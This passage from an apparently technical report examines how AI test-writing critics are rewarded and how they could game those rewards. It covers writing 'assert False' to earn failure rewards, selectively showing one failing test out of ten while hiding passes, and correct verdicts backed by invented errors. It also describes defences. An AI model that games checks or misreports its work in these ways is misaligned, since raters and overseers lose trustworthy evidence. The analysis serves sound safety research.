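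The effect of rewarding a check that raters also use is the main thing that carries over to failing tests. If developers reward a critic whenever its test fails, the critic may learn to write tests that fail on sound code as well as on faulty code. That would raise *r*, the failure rate on sound changes in the formula from the beginning, and make the word "FAILED" weaker evidence. Raters who look only for that word would then make more mistakes, even if they are as careful as before.

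The students spent more time on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, but most of that effort went into the kind of check that the model had learned to pass. A rater who reruns a critic's failing test ten times has a similar problem. Running the test on a version of the code known to be correct would be more useful, because a critic rewarded only for writing tests that fail has not been trained to pass that check.

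Readability probably matters for failing tests too. A rater who can't follow a long test with several mocks may rely on its result, as the students did with programs they couldn't follow. Nobody in this study judged such a test, so this is a prediction.

A critic also has more control over the evidence than the trained model had. The model wrote the programs, but the raters chose the inputs and expected answers. A critic that writes its own test chooses both, along with any mocks, so pressure on the critic could have a larger effect than the 18-point rise in this experiment. But raters may be more suspicious of a failure the critic shows them than of a pass they obtained themselves.

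## Training models to write tests that fail

What a test-writing critic learns depends on what its developers reward. They could give the reward in at least three ways:

| The critic earns a point if | A misleading test that earns it |
|---|---|
| the test fails on the program under review | Any of the five misleading date-parser tests, or simply `assert False` |
| the test fails there and passes on a known correct version | `test_hyphens`, if the known version happens to accept hyphens |
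| a rater accepts the test | `test_year_2000`, if the rater also thinks that 2000 was not a leap year |

To earn the first reward, a critic doesn't need to read the program at all, because `assert False` fails on everything.

The second reward is the fail-to-pass check. If the known version differs from the faulty parser only in its leap-year rule, none of the five misleading tests earns a point. But a known version that also accepts hyphens would pass `test_hyphens`, even though the task didn't ask for hyphens. The critic could then earn a point for failing a correct parser that accepts only slashes. Some of the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified also required behavior that the task didn't ask for.

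What earns the third reward depends on what the rater knows and has time to check.

### Finding the input and knowing the answer

A useful test needs an input that triggers the bug and the correct expected output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) reports a tension between the two, because inputs that trigger bugs tend to be unusual cases, for which the correct output is harder to work out.

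They measured this on 170 short Python problems, each with a faulty solution that already passed 50% to 95% of the problem's tests. The models wrote tests either from the problem description alone or after seeing the faulty program, with instructions to make it fail. The researchers also trained models for the task with a method called UTGen. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model:

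| | Input triggers the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Asked to make the program fail | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Trained with UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |

Asking for a failing test, without any training, raised the share of wrong expected outputs from 43% to 59%. A correct program would fail any test with a wrong expected output.

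The tension may partly be a weakness of small models. Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters showed it too, but Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o gave right answers slightly more often when asked to make the program fail. Even so, about 40% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were wrong.

UTGen trains a model by imitation, without a reward. Prasad and colleagues had the model plant faults in correct programs and suggest inputs, and kept the inputs for which the correct and faulty versions gave different outputs. They took each expected output from the correct version, then trained the model on the resulting tests. The training data therefore contained no invalid tests, provided that the programs assumed to be correct were correct.

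### Rewards that check the answer

Later systems use reinforcement learning, so the model tries its own tests and the reward has to deal with the bad ones. CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each puzzle, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A set of trusted tests first sorts the programs into correct and wrong ones. CURE then runs every program on every new test and scores the test as follows:

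- If all the correct programs pass, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
- If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

Suppose ten programs are correct and six are wrong. A valid test that catches four of the wrong ones scores 4. An invalid test that rejects a correct program and lets two wrong ones through scores −2. But a test that all 16 programs fail scores 0, the same as a valid test that all 16 pass.

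This makes sense for CURE's main purpose, choosing the program that passes the most tests, because a test that every program fails doesn't change the ranking. But in a critic's report, such a test is the worst kind, because the critic can use it to make any program look wrong. On a puzzle where none of the 16 programs is correct, it would even earn the highest available score.

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds an opposing model that supplies wrong programs that pass the test-writer's latest test, so the bugs become harder to find as training goes on. The test-writer's reward is the sum of three equally weighted parts: one for a correct expected output, one for a test that the faulty program fails, and one for the correct format. The test-writer can earn the second part only if it has earned the first.

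In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a test that a known solution passes and a wrong program fails, and 0 otherwise. A small model starting from scratch almost never gets this reward, so their system, TCS, begins with an easier stage that requires only that the known solution pass. The obvious shortcut in that stage is to copy the examples printed in the puzzle, so copied examples get no reward.

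In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and another to write tests. They use two models because a single model that sees its own program can write easy tests for it and collect the reward for passing them. The test-writer's reward is *αV* + (1 − *α*)*A*, where *V* is the share of its tests that are valid, *A* measures how hard the tests are for the program, and *α* is 0.5.

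| System | What happens to an invalid test | Valid tests before training | Valid tests after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTGen, 7B | Excluded from the training data | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| CURE, 7B | Scores zero or less if a correct program fails it | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| ATGen, 7B | Earns only the format part | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| TCS | Scores 0 | not given | about 75% after the first stage |
| Code-A1, 7B | Lowers *V* | 27.7% | 36.8% |

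(The CURE figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the TCS figure comes from its training puzzles. The systems used different problems, so the rows do not rank them.)

Training therefore made test-writers more reliable when the reward compared their answers with something trustworthy. The gains were large, but the models were small and worked on self-contained puzzles that involved no mocks, databases or web servers.

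A critic also has to recognise when a program has no bug. UTGen, ATGen and the second stage of TCS train only on faulty programs, for which a valid failing test always exists. If a program is correct, any test it fails is invalid. On such a program, the TCS reward would be 0 for an invalid test and presumably also 0 for submitting no test, so it would not teach the critic to withhold invalid tests. Code-A1 comes closer to teaching a critic to recognise correct programs, because valid tests that these programs pass still earn half the maximum reward.

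### Rewards that overlook wrong answers

Li and colleagues also tested different rewards for ATGen with the opponent removed. In one version, the model received one part of the reward for a correct expected output and another for any input that would expose the bug if paired with the correct output. It could therefore get the second part even when its own expected output was wrong. Another version rewarded only complete tests that were correct and exposed the bug.

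| Reward | Input triggers the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate payments for input and output | 62.6% | 44.7% | 30.1% |
| Payment only for both together | 47.5% | 67.7% | 29.7% |

Both versions produced about the same share of useful tests. With separate rewards, however, 55% of the tests had a wrong expected output and so would fail on correct code, compared with 32% in the other version.

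The formula from the start of this report, *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*r*), gives a rough estimate of how likely a program is to be faulty when a test fails. If 10% of programs are faulty and the model makes mistakes as often on sound programs as on faulty ones, a failing test raises the probability of a fault to at most 15% with separate rewards and 18% with the combined reward. The limit is 21% for the full 7B version of ATGen, so a single failing test is fairly weak evidence even when the reward is well designed.

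Code-A1 also tested a model of 1.5 billion parameters with *α* set to 0, so that validity earned no reward. Training became unstable, and the model's combined score for validity and bug detection ended at 3.94, compared with 7.14 at the usual setting and 3.63 for the untrained model.

In the other comparison, the model wrote only the test inputs during training, and the known solution supplied the outputs. When the model later had to write complete tests, its accuracy was 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%. Taking outputs from a known solution can therefore make every test valid during training but leave the model worse at writing valid tests by itself.

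None of these experiments used the first reward in its pure form, where any failure earns full marks. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards that ignore validity encourage reward hacking, and a model trained on this one would probably learn to write `assert False`, which always fails.

### Ten attempts, one report

Selecting which tests to show can have the same effect without training. In the earlier example, 10% of the flagged changes were faulty, and a test failed on 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, so a failure raised the probability of a fault to 40%. The critic could instead write ten tests for each change and show the rater only one that fails.

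If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass on a sound change is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The critic therefore finds a failure to show for 65% of the sound changes. It also finds one for practically all the faulty changes, because the chance that all ten pass there is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. For 1,000 flagged changes:

| | At least one test fails | All ten pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
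| Faulty change | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sound change | 586 | 314 | 900 |
| Total | 686 | 314 | 1,000 |

Only 100 of the 686 failures now come from faulty changes, so the probability of a fault drops from 40% to about 15%, even though the rater may see exactly the same test as before. AssertFlip's developers saw a milder version of this when they let the tool start over up to ten times, which added more bad tests than good ones.

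The remedy is to report every attempt. With the same figures, a rater who knows how many of the ten tests failed can conclude much more:

| Failing tests out of ten | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 6 | more than 99% |

A single failure in ten tests is strong evidence that the change is sound, since a faulty change would normally fail about six. A critic that hides the nine passes can therefore mislead a rater with tests that would be informative if shown in full.

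Independence is a strong assumption, because a critic that misremembers the leap-year rule may write ten tests with the same mistake. If all ten tests pass or fail together, selecting one failure to show does no extra harm and the probability stays at 40%, but ten failures are no stronger evidence than one. Real critics probably fall between independence and this extreme, so the true probability after a selected failure would lie between 15% and 40%, and the second table overstates what a rater can learn from several failures.

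The software that runs the tests should count the attempts, because rewarding a critic for convincing reports can also reward it for leaving attempts out. The count should include edited versions of the same test, because a critic that adjusts an expected value until something fails has made several attempts, even if it submits one file.

### When raters give the reward

The closest example of the third reward is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticise code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT invented problems less often. Rewarding human approval evidently does not always make a critic less honest.

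OpenAI had some of its raters insert a bug into code and then compare critiques of that code, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found the bug. A rater reviewing unfamiliar code doesn't know beforehand which bugs to look for.

OpenAI also used a search to select critiques that scored well with a model of the raters' preferences, and could adjust how aggressively the search looked for problems. A more aggressive search finds more real bugs but also produces more invented ones.

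A critic can also receive full reward for a correct verdict supported by false reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this risk in a model that grades mathematical proofs. The reward depended on whether the model's grade matched an expert's, so the model could correctly give a flawed proof a low grade while listing errors that weren't there. `test_valid_field` has the same defect, since its claim about the parser is true but it fails for an unrelated reason.

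Companies already collect developer approval that could serve as a training reward. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks all of the company's internal code changes and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. Trębacz also warns that developers may over-rely on such checks and that models may game them. A positive reaction shows that a developer liked a comment, but the comment may still be wrong.

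None of these studies trained a critic on human verdicts about tests that the critic wrote and the raters could run. We can only infer that such a critic would learn to produce convincing spurious failures, based on Wen and colleagues' training of models to write programs that pass simple tests, ATGen's results with a looser reward, and people's frequent errors in judging expected values. The inference is reasonable, but this evidence doesn't show how large the effect would be or whether raters would learn to spot the tricks as training went on.

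### Defences and what defeats them

A trusted correct version of the program is the best defence in these experiments, but it is often unavailable. Even among published puzzles, Xu and colleagues could use only 6,318 of the 25,433 in their source, after removing those with too few tests or without a solution that passed them all. CURE needs no correct program, but Liang and colleagues point out that it still depends on trusted tests to label the programs. Developers can train models on puzzles with known answers and hope the models will also write valid tests for new code, but the puzzle scores do not measure whether they do.

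When no correct program is available, agreement among AI outputs can be used instead. *CoSPlay* (2026) groups AI-written programs by their outputs and finds that programs in larger groups are more often correct. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) has a model complete the same test many times and keeps the most frequent version. Prasad and colleagues took a majority vote over eight predictions of each expected output. When they removed the vote, the share of programs that Qwen2.5 7B repaired using UTGen's tests fell from 37.5% to 26.2%.

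Agreement works because there are usually many ways to be wrong, so incorrect programs and incorrect tests seldom match. Wang and colleagues note in the CURE paper that agreement can fail for ambiguous problems and for questions with only two possible answers. Whether 29 February 2000 existed is a question of the second kind, so if most of the programs get the leap-year rule wrong in the same way, they will agree with `test_year_2000` and outvote the correct ones.

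*BACE* (2026) describes how this can get worse over several rounds. Faulty tests lower the scores of correct programs, so the system edits those programs to satisfy the tests and drifts from the original requirement. AgentCoder, an earlier system that revised its programs using generated tests, solved 52.1% of the problems, while the same model without tests solved 57.5%. The paper attributes AgentCoder's lower score to faulty tests.

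Developers could also penalize the critic when a rater rejects its report. Suppose an accepted report adds 1 point, a rejected one subtracts 3, and silence scores 0. Reporting then raises the critic's expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 75%. That would discourage wild guesses, but the incentive depends on whether raters accept a report, not on whether it is true. Even if a subtle bug is certain to be real, reporting it lowers the expected score when raters would accept the report only half the time. A false report that fools 80% of raters still raises it.

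ATGen's results fit the idea that strict rewards push a model towards easier cases. When only complete and correct tests earned a reward, the model's inputs triggered the bug 47.5% of the time, down from 62.6%. The share of useful tests hardly changed, but that average could hide a drop in how many of the hardest bugs the tests caught.

A second model can look for flaws in the test before a rater sees it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* adds a model that checks whether the errors reported by a grading model exist and whether they justify the grade, and uses its verdicts to train the grading model. For code, the second model could try to write a program that meets the description but fails the test. For example, a parser that accepts only slashes would show that `test_hyphens` is flawed, without anyone having to supply a trusted version of the program.

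The attacker has to interpret the description correctly, so, like AnyPoC's checker, it can make the same mistakes as the critic. An attacker rewarded for every test it defeats also has an incentive to reject good tests, for example by writing a program that breaks an unstated but obvious requirement. Someone still has to decide whether that program is acceptable, though judging one concrete program may be easier than imagining every correct one.
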